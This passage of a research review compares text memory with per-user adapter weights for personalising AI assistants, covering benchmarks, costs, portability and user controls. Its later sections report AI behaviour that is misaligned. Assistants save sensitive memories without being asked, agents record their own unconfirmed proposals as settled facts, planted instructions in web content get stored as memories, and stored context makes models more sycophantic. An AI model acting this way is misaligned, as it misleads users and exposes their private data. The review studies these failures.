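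Deng then restricted the model's output to the digits from one to five and reports that accuracy rose to 100%. The paper concludes that the adapters had already learned the ratings but had stopped following instructions. This is hard to believe. When Deng accepted any reply that contained a digit from one to five, only 34.2% of those replies were right, so forcing the model to produce a digit shouldn't have made all of them right. Five reviews are also unlikely to be enough to predict a stranger's ratings perfectly. Something else probably differed between the two runs. For example, some test reviews may also have appeared in the training data. The 31.5% figure is more believable, but it comes from adapters trained on very little data. It also can't be compared with retrieval, because the main test on ratings didn't include a retrieval system.

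### DPPM's lead over text memory

The strongest results for weights come from DPPM, Chen and colleagues' system for turning a user's conversation history into an adapter without a training run for each user. They tested it on PersonaMem-v2 and PrefEval. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether a model can pick up what users reveal indirectly over about 32,000 tokens of conversation. In PrefEval, a user expresses a preference, and 10, 70 or 300 turns later the model has to answer a question where that preference matters.

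The table shows the main results as percentages of correct answers. All the systems use the same base model, which has 4 billion weights.

| What the model has | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.54 | 37.72 |
| Whole history in context | 32.96 | 45.31 |
| Ten retrieved passages | 32.50 | 57.96 |
| Mem0's text memory | 30.46 | 75.49 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, used directly | 24.86 | 30.06 |
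| RPMem | 45.73 | 82.47 |
| DPPM | 54.22 | 86.79 |
| Correct facts about the user, as text | 61.08 | 93.52 |

DPPM beat the best text memory by 21 points on PersonaMem-v2 and 11 on PrefEval. As PrefEval conversations grew from 10 to 300 turns, DPPM's score rose from 85% to 88%, while the score for retrieved passages fell from about 66% to 51%.

But Chen and colleagues trained DPPM separately for each benchmark, on 18,527 questions with their correct answers for PersonaMem-v2 and 7,380 for PrefEval. The test questions involved different simulated users in one benchmark and different topics in the other, so DPPM couldn't have memorised the answers. It could still have learned what kind of answer scores well on each benchmark. The paper describes no such training for the text memories.

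The other weight-based systems suggest how much this training matters. RPMem, the only one that came close to DPPM, had the same training. Doc-to-LoRA had none on these benchmarks and did worse than giving the model no history at all. Metis, a memory built into a language model, did little better than the text systems on PersonaMem-v2 when Chen and colleagues tested it as released. Even its largest version, with 27 billion weights, scored 34.68% there and 43.21% on PrefEval. The large gap in the results is therefore between systems trained for these tests and systems that weren't, and storing memory in weights was not enough to produce it.

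Practice would help a model learn PersonaMem-v2's conventions. Some questions test whether the model respects a request to stop using something the user said, others whether it withholds private details, and others whether it avoids attributing a friend's tastes to the user. A system with a text memory and general instructions has to work out which responses the benchmark scores as correct in such cases, whereas DPPM was trained on thousands of examples.

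None of this undermines DPPM's lead over RPMem, since both had the same training and almost the same number of trainable weights. On questions about other people's information, accuracy rose from 13.68% with RPMem to 50.23% with DPPM, so the design does help. But the test doesn't show whether a text memory with equal training would have done as well.

### Where text memory loses

The last row of the table is a reference run in which Chen and colleagues gave the base model, with no special training, an annotated description of the user as text. This beat DPPM by about 7 points on each benchmark. So the model can use text about a person quite well if the text is right. The text memories lack a good way to turn a long history into a short, correct description.

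To see how much each system loses on the way, treat the difference between no history and the correct facts as the most that memory could add. The share that a system achieves is

(score − score with no history) / (score with correct facts − score with no history)

With the whole history in context, the model achieves only 14% of the possible gain on each benchmark. The history contains everything it needs, but a model of this size mostly fails to find the information or identify it as relevant. Mem0 achieves 68% on PrefEval but only 6% on PersonaMem-v2, probably because it extracts facts from conversations, which is much easier when users express a preference than when they only hint at it. DPPM achieves 88% on PrefEval and 79% on PersonaMem-v2.

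Ana's diet is the easier kind of preference to learn because she stated it outright. If she had only kept choosing vegetarian restaurants, a program that looks for facts to write down might have saved each restaurant's name and missed the pattern.

The reference run probably overstates somewhat how well text memory works, because an annotated description contains fewer irrelevant details than a real memory would. A system trained on the benchmark could still score higher, since training can teach it things that aren't in any description of the user. Even when given the correct facts, the model got 39% of the PersonaMem-v2 questions wrong, and better memory alone won't fix those errors.

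### When the number of facts grows

Li argues that storing facts about a user in weights works better than retrieval once there are more than about a hundred facts to search. Li's own system, which combines each user's rows in an Engram lookup table with a shared reasoning adapter, correctly answered 44% of questions that required some inference from a user's facts. A retrieval system with a model about 2.5 times as large did better with a smaller store, but worse once the store held 100 facts. With 1,000 facts, it was about 14 points behind.

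Only the search had to deal with the extra facts, which were about other people. The lookup table always held just the user's own 34 facts, so this isn't the comparison a developer would want. A bigger model would not have made a fuller table work well, since recall of 1,000 facts was 35% on a smaller model and 28% on the largest.

Retrieval also did better when it was given Li's shared reasoning adapter, which the table already used. Its accuracy then fell only from 54% to 47%, staying above that of Li's system at both ends of the range. Most of retrieval's apparent weakness came from lacking a model trained to reason about retrieved facts.

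In Li's tests of direct recall, the better method depended on how the question was worded. With 100 facts, retrieval was nearly perfect when the question used the same words as the stored fact, while the table gave the right word first 68% of the time. When Li reworded the questions, retrieval fell to 75% at best and the table reached 96.9%, but this required storing each fact in the table under every anticipated rewording. A text store could also keep several wordings of each entry, but Li's comparison didn't test this.

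In another test, on the LoCoMo benchmark of long conversations, the table had an even larger advantage. The retrieval systems stored the sentences from the conversation that contained the evidence for each answer, while the table stored the test question itself with its correct answer. On questions that combine several facts, the table scored 0.299 for word overlap with the right answer, and the best retrieval system scored 0.108. This mostly shows that the table can return an answer already stored in it. On questions that called for a longer passage from the conversation, retrieval scored higher, at 0.338 to 0.159.

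The result here also depended on the scoring method. The simpler version of the table was trained only on the first token of each answer. It beat retrieval on word overlap for questions about single facts, but lost when another model judged whether the whole answer was right. When trained on the full answer, the table beat retrieval again on the larger models.

### Larger models and trained memory managers

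The largest model that answered questions in any of these four studies has 27 billion weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The assistants people use every day run on much more capable models. Other evidence suggests that text gains more than adapters do as models improve. In *TSUBASA*, adding an adapter to text notes helped much less on a model with 32 billion weights than on one with 14 billion. In the Samsung researchers' study of expiring facts, retrieval supplied with the true lifetimes did much better with a larger model. Deng's style result is consistent with this, since the adapter's advantage disappeared on the model that was already better at predicting the stories.

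These results are few, and none involves the best current models. A frontier model would probably make more use of a 32,000-token history than Chen and colleagues' 4-billion-weight model did, and that alone would remove a good part of DPPM's lead. An adapter could still be worth having for habits that a handful of retrieved items don't reveal, such as how generously someone rates products.

The results also depend on which text memory is compared with weights. Chen and colleagues cite the trained memory that Han and colleagues built with personal checklists, but don't include it in their comparison. Li cites *Memory-R1*, which also has a trained memory manager, but compares the lookup table only with untrained retrieval. Both omissions favour weights. *Memory-R1* did much better than Mem0 on LoCoMo, although its answering model was trained too, and in the study of expiring facts a trained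 text manager did nearly as well as the adapter.

Han and colleagues' 76.8% and DPPM's 54.22% are not comparable. Han and colleagues used the original PersonaMem, while Chen and colleagues tested DPPM on the second version with a different base model.

### What a fair comparison needs

In *Evoking User Memory* (2026), all the retrieval methods search the same stored memories, so any difference between them comes from how they search. A comparison of text memory with model weights can't use a shared store, but it can keep nearly everything else the same: the base model, the users' histories, the instructions and the training questions.

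For PersonaMem-v2, that would mean giving a text memory manager the same 18,527 training questions as DPPM and rewarding it when its notes lead to the right answer. It would also mean giving the adapter examples of questions where the right answer is that the user never said. If one approach can use a skill learned from other people's data, as with Li's shared reasoning adapter, the other should have it too. Neither should have seen the test questions or their answers.

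The researchers would also need to run the base model with no history, with the whole history and with the correct facts. Without the run on correct facts, Chen and colleagues' results would have seemed to show that a model can't make good use of text about a person. The researchers should also test a combined system and measure its gain against the better of its two parts. In Salemi and Zamani's work, combining retrieval and adapters gave a gain of 15.98%, but retrieval alone gave 14.92%.

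Evaluations should score style, recall, abstention and the handling of changed facts separately. A company could then choose, for instance, an assistant that imitates Ana's emails a little less well over one that invents an allergy. The people whose writing the model imitates should help judge style, since language models from different companies couldn't agree on which version was closer.

Finally, the test should follow users from the beginning. Most of the adapters in these studies learned from a complete history all at once, and they worked best for the users with the most data. Ana's assistant would get one message about her diet in March and a conflicting one in September. A useful comparison would score each system after her third, hundredth and thousandth messages, and show when, if ever, training an adapter for her becomes worthwhile.

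## What each approach costs and what survives a change of model

An adapter requires some storage and a training run. A written profile takes up almost no storage, but the model has to process it again with every question. Which is cheaper depends on how often someone uses the assistant and how the company runs its model.

### Storage and tokens

Take a model with 32 layers whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, a common shape for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Suppose Ana has a rank-16 LoRA adapter on two square matrices in each layer. For each matrix, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has the reverse, so the adapter contains

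32 × 2 × (16 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 16) = 8,388,608 numbers

At two bytes each, that is about 16.8 megabytes. A written profile of 2,000 tokens takes about 8 kilobytes, at roughly four characters per token.

Li's rows in the Engram lookup table fall between the two. Li's detailed results show that a user's whole table takes 88 kilobytes at 100 facts, or about 0.9 kilobytes per fact, though Li writes at one point that each row takes 88 kilobytes. Ana's first memory entry, "[12 March 2026] - Is vegetarian.", takes 32 bytes.

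| Stored for each user | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile of 2,000 tokens | 8 KB | 8 GB |
| Engram rows for 100 facts | 88 KB | 88 GB |
| Li's LoRA adapter | 14.2 MB | 14.2 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter from the example | 16.8 MB | 16.8 TB |

Text loses some of its storage advantage if the company also keeps a search index. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, extracted about 206 facts from each long conversation history and stored a vector of 1,536 numbers for each fact. At the usual four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 1.3 megabytes per user, far more than the facts themselves. Storage alone is still a weak argument against adapters, because 16.8 terabytes fits on a single large hard disk.

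Putting a user's profile in the context gives the model more to read with every question, which an adapter avoids. If Ana's profile is 2,000 tokens long and she asks 50 questions a day, the model reads 100,000 extra tokens a day.

### How caching changes the sums

When a model reads a token, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for it, which later tokens use. With prompt caching, the provider saves these vectors and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, OpenAI (for its GPT-5 models) and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal price for cached input. If Ana's profile stays in the cache all day, her 50 questions cost as much as

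2,000 + 49 × 200 = 11,800

tokens at full price, instead of 100,000.

Whether an adapter saves money can depend on caching. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's figures for GPT-5-mini work out to $0.25 per million input tokens, so reading Ana's profile costs about 75 cents a month without caching and 9 cents with it. If a developer retrains her adapter once a month, taking five minutes on a GPU that rents for an illustrative $2 an hour, the training costs 17 cents. That is cheaper than reading the profile without caching, but more expensive than reading it with caching. If the model cost ten times as much per token, the adapter would be cheaper in both cases.

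Real use lies between these cases. Providers don't keep cached text indefinitely, so a long gap between questions can mean paying full price again. Editing an entry also forces the model to reprocess everything after it.

The cached vectors also take up GPU memory. In the example model, if keys and values have the full width of 4,096, each token needs 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers, or about half a megabyte. The 8-kilobyte profile, which is far smaller than the adapter on disk, then takes up about a gigabyte, over 60 times the size of the adapter. Many newer models cut the memory per token to a quarter or less, but at a quarter the profile would still take 16 times as much memory as the adapter.

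Adapters make it harder for users to share a cache. A company normally puts the same long instructions before every user's question, so the server can cache the vectors the model computes from them and reuse them for everyone. Ana's adapter changes those vectors, so the server needs a separate cached copy for her.

### Serving many adapters at once

A server saves work by processing many users' requests together. All the requests use the same base weights, so the GPU can load each matrix once and apply it to the whole batch. If each user has an adapter, Ana's request also needs her adapter matrices A and B, and the next request needs someone else's.

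A few adapters barely slow serving, but many can slow it a great deal. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found minimal overhead from switching between three adapters in vLLM, a widely used serving program. *LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM's output per second fell as the number of different adapters grew. The paper's own system skips some of the adapter computation, which made serving a model with 7 billion weights 1.12 times as fast with four adapters and 3.02 times as fast with 128. Since the time saved was adapter computation, the adapters had apparently been taking up about two thirds of the running time in the test with 128.

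Adapters also take up memory needed for the key and value vectors of the conversations. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) tested up to 512 adapters and found that standard ones left so little room that the server had to split up batches and interrupt requests. Making the adapters 16 times smaller raised peak output by up to 17.9%. Mixing adapters of different ranks slows a server too, and *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) cut the number of GPUs needed by up to 50% by placing adapters more carefully.

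The memory needed therefore depends largely on the size of each adapter. In *Scute* (2026), one GPU served 1,024 customers using types of adapter that take a few megabytes each. The LoRA adapters needed to match one of these methods took 0.34 gigabytes each, or about 350 gigabytes for all the customers. The example adapters, at 16.8 megabytes each, would take 17 gigabytes for the same number of customers. An adapter needs to be on a GPU only while its user is using the assistant, so a service with a million users can keep most adapters in cheaper memory.

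### The claim of a hundred times fewer tokens

In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Dan Biderman of the start-up Engram says that training a team's knowledge into the weights can mean "100x fewer tokens". His example is a model that answers within 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000, which would be a thousandfold cut. These are the company's own figures, and he doesn't describe any test that produced them.

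Text memory can achieve a similar saving compared with rereading the whole history. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, the histories averaged about 101,600 tokens, and text memory added an average of 1,046 tokens to the context for each question, about 97 times fewer. An adapter could save only those remaining thousand or so tokens. Biderman may also be counting tokens that a model spends on searching and reasoning, which this test doesn't measure.

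Cost fell much less than the token count. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared two totals for N questions about the same history:

Full history: first reading + (N − 1) × cached reading = $0.0265 + (N − 1) × $0.0036

Text memory: writing + N × reading = $0.0437 + N × $0.0013

Text memory becomes cheaper than rereading the full history at the tenth question and costs 26% less by the twentieth. Caching removes much of text memory's advantage by making later readings of the history cheaper than the first. Without caching, text memory would already be cheaper at the second question. The calculation assumes that nothing new arrives after the program has written the facts, whereas a real assistant has to keep adding new ones.

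The saving came with a large loss of accuracy. On LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with the full history but only 49.0% with the text memory. On LoCoMo, the scores were 92.9% and 57.7%. The gap on PersonaMem-v2 was only seven points. In one failure, similar to Ana's case, a user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the model still answered two when it used the text memory. These results come from one fairly simple memory system, but they show that token savings are hard to judge without also measuring accuracy.

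### Why an adapter can't simply move

A developer needs access to a model's weights to compute gradients, but the companies behind closed models run them on their own servers and return only the answers. Biderman says Engram can partner with such companies, but Ana could then use the adapter only where that company runs its model.

Even with open weights, an adapter fits only the model it was trained on. Another model's matrices may be a different size, in which case BA can't be added to them. Even if the sizes match, the numbers inside the two models represent different things. For example, a model's internal state might have two numbers, the first high for questions about food and the second high for questions about work. An adapter with A = (1, 0) would respond to questions about food. If a new model stored the same information in the opposite order, that adapter would respond to questions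 about work. Someone who knew about the swap could change A to (0, 1), but real models have thousands of dimensions that don't match one to one.

Some researchers try to convert an existing adapter to work with a new model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions in the two models' weight matrices and converts the adapter mathematically, without training data or further training. It reports strong results across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) does something similar between versions of image generators, relying on strong correlations between their layers. An approximate conversion may well preserve a style or a skill, but facts about a person leave less room for error, because an adapter that gets Ana's allergy even slightly wrong is no use to her.

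The developer could instead retrain each user's adapter, if someone has kept the training examples. At five minutes each, adapters for a million users would take about 83,000 hours of GPU time. A hypernetwork such as Doc-to-LoRA could produce them much faster, but the developer would first have to train one for the new base model.

A memory stored as vectors of numbers can still be moved between models. *MIGRO* (2026) kept a memory state separate from the model and passed it from a Qwen model to a Ministral model and then to a Gemma model without rebuilding it. It outperformed keyword search and a window of recent history with all three. Besides matching the width of the vectors, the system had to combine fragments of words into a form the next model could use, because the models split words into tokens differently.

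### Moving text between companies

Users of the big consumer assistants have been able to test Letta's claim of portability since 2 March 2026, when Anthropic made its import tool available to free users. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026), the user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant and then gives the reply to Claude. The prompt begins with a request to "list every memory you have stored about me".

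Google followed on 26 March. A user can move a summary in the same way or upload a ZIP file of past chats (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Google limits uploads to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). It first left out Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but The Decoder has since reported that the tools are coming to Europe.

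Google's prompt, reproduced in 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps*, is more selective than Anthropic's. It covers five categories: demographic information, interests and preferences, relationships, dated events and plans, and instructions. It also asks the old assistant to support each entry with a dated quotation from the user where possible. This would help Ana a great deal, because her own words from September would show Gemini what she did and didn't say.

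Other parts of the prompt could also lose information. It covers instructions only if the old assistant has saved them as memories, so it leaves out Ana's request for short answers if that appears only in an old chat. Interests have to be "sustained". No category mentions health, so the old assistant has to decide whether an allergy fits any of them.

In Google's demonstration, the result is a log described in its own text as "a durable synthesis". Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that no person wrote the log; the old system assembled it from passing remarks, and it records what that system inferred the user meant. The new assistant therefore has to interpret the old model's interpretation of Ana.

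This route can't transfer much of what an adapter has learned. An assistant with per-user weights could answer the prompt only with what it could put into words, and it might invent facts, as Deng's adapters did.

### When another model reads the notes

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this directly. They wrote 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so that a model could know them only from memory. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each turned the histories into free-form notes and into a graph with a fixed set of relations. Each model then answered questions using its own notes and graphs and those written by the other model.

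| What the model had | Llama's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Graph written by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Graph written by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| Full history | 71.2% | 91.1% |

When the models answered from notes, accuracy depended mainly on which model had written them. Qwen's notes kept more of the evidence and worked equally well for both models. If a company upgraded from Llama to Qwen but kept Llama's notes, accuracy would fall slightly, from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen uses the full history better. With notes written by Qwen, accuracy would be 47.2%.

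Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the errors made with notes to information that the writer had left out or damaged. Rewriting the notes to suit the new reader didn't help, though they completed only part of that test. The graph transferred almost perfectly between models, but they had designed its relations around the facts in these histories. A graph for Ana would need a relation for diets and a way to record that a request applies only during working hours.

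*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger problem when models read notes written by other models. Seven models wrote notes on questions that required combining several facts, and each then answered from its own notes and from the others'. Models scored higher with their own notes, by 13.7 points on one set of questions and 25.9 on another, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. A step trained to rewrite notes for the particular model reading them closed both gaps. It also nearly doubled the average scores, so it must have improved the notes in general too. The notes were intermediate steps in answering a question, not memories of a person, and each set had only 34 questions.

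Changing the model that reads the memory could affect personal preferences differently. Given the same complete entry, "Wants short answers during working hours", one model might write two sentences and another three paragraphs. Ana could reduce this risk by keeping an example of an answer she liked beside the rule.

The search index can also fail during an upgrade. An index made by one search model doesn't match questions encoded by another, even if both use vectors of the same length. When Goyal and Ray replaced the whole index with one from a newer search model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When half the entries still came from the old model, it rose by only 5.0 points, and the system gave no error. Rebuilding the index cost about 1.3 cents per history, so there is little reason to rebuild only part of it.

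Repairing poor notes is much harder. Rewriting the existing notes never brought a history back to 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. When Qwen worked from the original conversations instead, it reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of 76 cents. Llama ran out of output tokens every time. Both kinds of memory therefore depend on the original conversations when the model changes, either for writing better notes or for training a new adapter, so it is worth Ana bringing the ZIP file of her old chats along with the summary.

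## Whether users have control in practice

Suppose Ana wants her assistant to stop treating her as a vegetarian. The assistant must store that belief in a form someone can change, the company must give her a way to change it, and she must find that control, use it and get the result she intended. The usual argument for external memory, that text is easy to edit, covers only the first of these conditions. Ana can't edit a line of text on a company's server if the company shows her only a paraphrase. A company that stores the belief in the weights of a per-user adapter could still give her a correction form and retrain the adapter whenever she used it.

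### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show their users

*MemoSync* (2026), a study of programmers' AI agents, used two ordinary memory displays as baselines. One shows a summary, which people can change only by typing a request into a box beside it. The other shows the text file where the agent keeps its memory. Similarly, among the big consumer assistants, ChatGPT and Gemini now show summaries, while Claude has replaced its summary with a list of entries.

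| Assistant | What the user sees | How the user corrects it | How the user removes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details; some users can switch back to a list of saved memories | Type a correction, or highlight the wrong passage | Delete the memory, the chats and any uploaded files, and disconnect other apps |
| Claude | A list of topics, each of which opens as text | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Reset the memory and delete the chats |
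| Gemini | A generated summary, sorted into categories | Edit the summary, or describe the change in a text box | Turn off memory, delete the chats and stop Google keeping activity |

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's summary "a high-level view" and warns that it may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't list individually. Ana could find nothing about her diet in the summary and still get vegetarian recipes because ChatGPT had found her March conversation. If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less but keeps the original source. Turning memory off also leaves her chats in place. If she turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from them, and a belief about her that she thought she had removed could come back.

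Below an answer, ChatGPT can also list the chats, files or memories that contributed to it. This list is probably more useful to Ana than the summary, because she can start from the answer that went wrong. OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete too.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person describes having used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning a set of fixed instructions. A summary that ChatGPT keeps rewriting is a poor place for such instructions. ChatGPT has a separate setting for custom instructions, but someone who had built up a list of memories over two years would have to notice the change and move the instructions there.

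Claude gives users the most direct view of what it remembers. Anthropic says that everything Claude remembers appears under a heading called Topics, so Ana could open the topic about food and rewrite it. This gives her a better view than the earlier summary did. With that summary, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory, but now the topics saved from it remain.

Claude also leaves sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics out of its memory unless the user turns on a setting. This protects people who mention an illness in passing, but it also means that unless Ana turns the setting on, she has to mention her nut allergy each time she asks for a recipe.

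Google launched Gemini's Memory summary on 10 November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes categories for a user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, along with a history of changes. Officially, the feature is only for adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge could open it on a free account elsewhere. It also requires users to let Google keep a record of their activity, so someone who has turned that record off for privacy can't use the page that shows what Gemini remembers.

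Gemini generates its Memory summary page from what it has stored, and Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, calls the page a "snapshot view". The day after the launch, Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested deletion by telling Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had information that she had made a change concerning cats. If the deleted fact were a pregnancy or a debt, a record that the user had removed something on that subject would reveal most of it.

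Gemini treats information differently when users explicitly ask it to remember something, and Google lets them view, edit and delete each of these items separately. In October, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) reported an unfinished "Remembered items" page for text and images saved this way. If Google releases the page, users would have a precise list of what they asked Gemini to keep and a summary of what it keeps without being asked.

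### What real memories contain

Entries that an assistant creates by itself are far more common, at least in ChatGPT. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 80 regular users who had requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under European law and donated them to research. The histories of 65 of these users together contained 2,050 memories from the older saved-memory system.

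Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message containing a request such as "remember", "note that" or "forget". ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request. A keyword search would miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many to change the result. So a person who remembers only what they told ChatGPT to save will have little idea of what it has stored.

About 7% of the memories concerned subjects that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often health, and 54% of the participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. But about 144 of the 2,050 memories were sensitive, and only 84 of all the memories followed a request, so ChatGPT must have saved some sensitive ones without being asked. The exact share is uncertain because a language model labelled the memories,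 and it agreed with the human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

Fifty-two percent of the memories described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal. One recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to doctors and money.

The accuracy of the memories is harder to judge. Dash and colleagues measured the share of each memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. The average was 84%, which their summary describes as 84% of memories being "directly grounded" in what users wrote. A false memory could score well on this measure, particularly if it repeated an older one.

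Another of their tests is a better guide. A language model judged whether each memory followed from the history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the apparently unsupported memories came from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see, so the real error rate may be lower. Users with memories had about 32 each, so a 9% rate would mean about three doubtful memories per person.

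Users can correct a system's inferences more easily if they can tell which entries are inferences. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that memory pages show what users said separately from what the system concluded. In Ana's September entry, "Eats fish but no meat", the part about fish comes from what she said, and the memory manager guessed the rest. If the page marked the difference, she would know which part to check.

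### Whether people read and correct what is stored

Researchers worked on user control long before language models. In the 1990s, Judy Kay developed a toolkit for user models that kept the evidence behind each belief about a user, so that the user could see what it was based on. In 1995, Susan Bull and Helen Pain described Mr Collins, a program for teaching where pronouns go in Portuguese. A student could dispute the program's estimate of what they knew, and the program could respond by testing them. But Mr Collins covered only one point of grammar, which its users were already studying. A personalised assistant may store beliefs about a user's work, friends and health, even when the user opened it to ask about something unrelated, such as dinner.

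Many people don't know there is anything to inspect. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought that memory lasted only for the current conversation. Someone who believes this would have no reason to look for an entry saved months earlier. Another participant wasn't sure that a memory function existed, and an AI researcher in the group had never used it.

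Others believed that ChatGPT remembered them by training on their conversations. The memory feature doesn't work this way, but the confusion is understandable because OpenAI may separately train its general models on chats. Someone who confuses the two may delete a memory and think they have withdrawn it from training, or turn off training and think that ChatGPT will forget them.

The participants wanted to approve memories as the assistant created them, and to edit, sort and delete them afterwards. In practice, they mostly avoided the problem by holding back private details, disguising them or not using the feature. This works, but it leaves the assistant without information that could improve its answers.

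Dash and colleagues built a tool that helps users protect themselves in this way. It warns them when a message may produce a sensitive memory and suggests another wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the reworded messages no longer connected the sensitive fact to the user. However, the assistant then answers without knowing that the question is about the user, who may have wanted advice for their own case.

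Neither study counted how often people open their memory page and fix a mistake. The audit would have caught a request to forget something in a chat, but not an edit made in the settings. The interviews show what people say they want, but people who ask for detailed controls may never use them. Without such counts, nobody can say how much users benefit from readable memory in practice.

### Stale, planted and misplaced memories

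A memory entry can also cause trouble while the user has no reason to look at it. For example, Illingworth's forgotten rule about peer-reviewed papers caused trouble even though it was stored in plain text.

Some memory entries record agreements that never happened. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined proposals that two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had made and the user had never acknowledged. The agents recorded between 86% and 100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information. For example, if Ana's assistant offers to plan seafood dinners every Friday and she changes the subject, it may still record that she has seafood on Fridays. When it later rereads this entry, it can't tell that the idea was its own. The agents also sometimes stored a proposal without its conditions.

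Other people can plant entries too. An assistant that reads web pages, emails and shared documents may mistake an instruction in them for one from the user and save it. Microsoft's security researchers warned in February 2026 that companies were doing this to get assistants to recommend them. If Ana can read the list, she may notice an entry she never wrote, but if ChatGPT creates 96% of its entries without being asked, an unfamiliar one won't look suspicious. A label showing each entry's source, such as "from a web page you opened on 3 October", would warn her much more clearly than the entry alone.

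Even a correct memory entry can come up at the wrong moment. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with people who use chatbots as companions or for role-play and private conversation. One interviewee reported bad experiences with memory "every three or four days". The interviews suggest that a chatbot should consider the user's present situation and mood before mentioning the past, and should notice when the user has tried to close a subject. Deleting such an entry is a clumsy remedy, because the user may want the chatbot to know about a bereavement but not to raise it during a game.

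People may also want help with something without the assistant remembering it. In one scenario from *What should AI forget?* (2026), someone asks how to talk to a partner who keeps cancelling plans. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats work for this if the user thinks to use one before starting the conversation.

Memory can also make an assistant more flattering. If the store records that Ana is proud of her new diet, the model may praise a meal plan it would otherwise have criticised. She would see nothing wrong with that entry, because it is true. Jain and colleagues tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree with users more when given context from these conversations, and a memory profile of the user produced the largest increases. The size of the effect varied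 considerably between models. Some also became more agreeable when given conversations that didn't come from the user, so part of the effect may come from the length of the context rather than from information about the user.

### When people prefer an answer without memory

If relevant and accurate memories can make an answer worse, a developer needs to know when people want the assistant to use them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested this with 87 people and their own memories. Each participant had ChatGPT produce a profile from their past conversations, edited it, and added recent events. A model then answered questions from the participant's history twice, once with nine retrieved memories in its context and once with none. Participants chose the better answer and were not told to favour the personal one.

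The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories. The bottom three rows of the table show each model's results with ordinary instructions.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where appropriate (ordinary) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
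| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, ordinary | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Memory gave no overall advantage with ordinary instructions, and people liked the answers less when the model was told to use memory more. Results varied more between models than between instructions. People preferred GPT's and Claude's answers with memory, but they rejected Gemini's answers with memory nearly twice as often as they chose them. How a model uses memories therefore seems to matter more than whether it has them.

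Memory may still be useful in everyday conversation despite these results. The researchers kept only the 15 questions, out of about 100 per person, where memory changed the answer most. They also tested single answers, whereas much of the benefit of memory comes from not having to repeat oneself over many conversations. Preferences were also not very stable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time.

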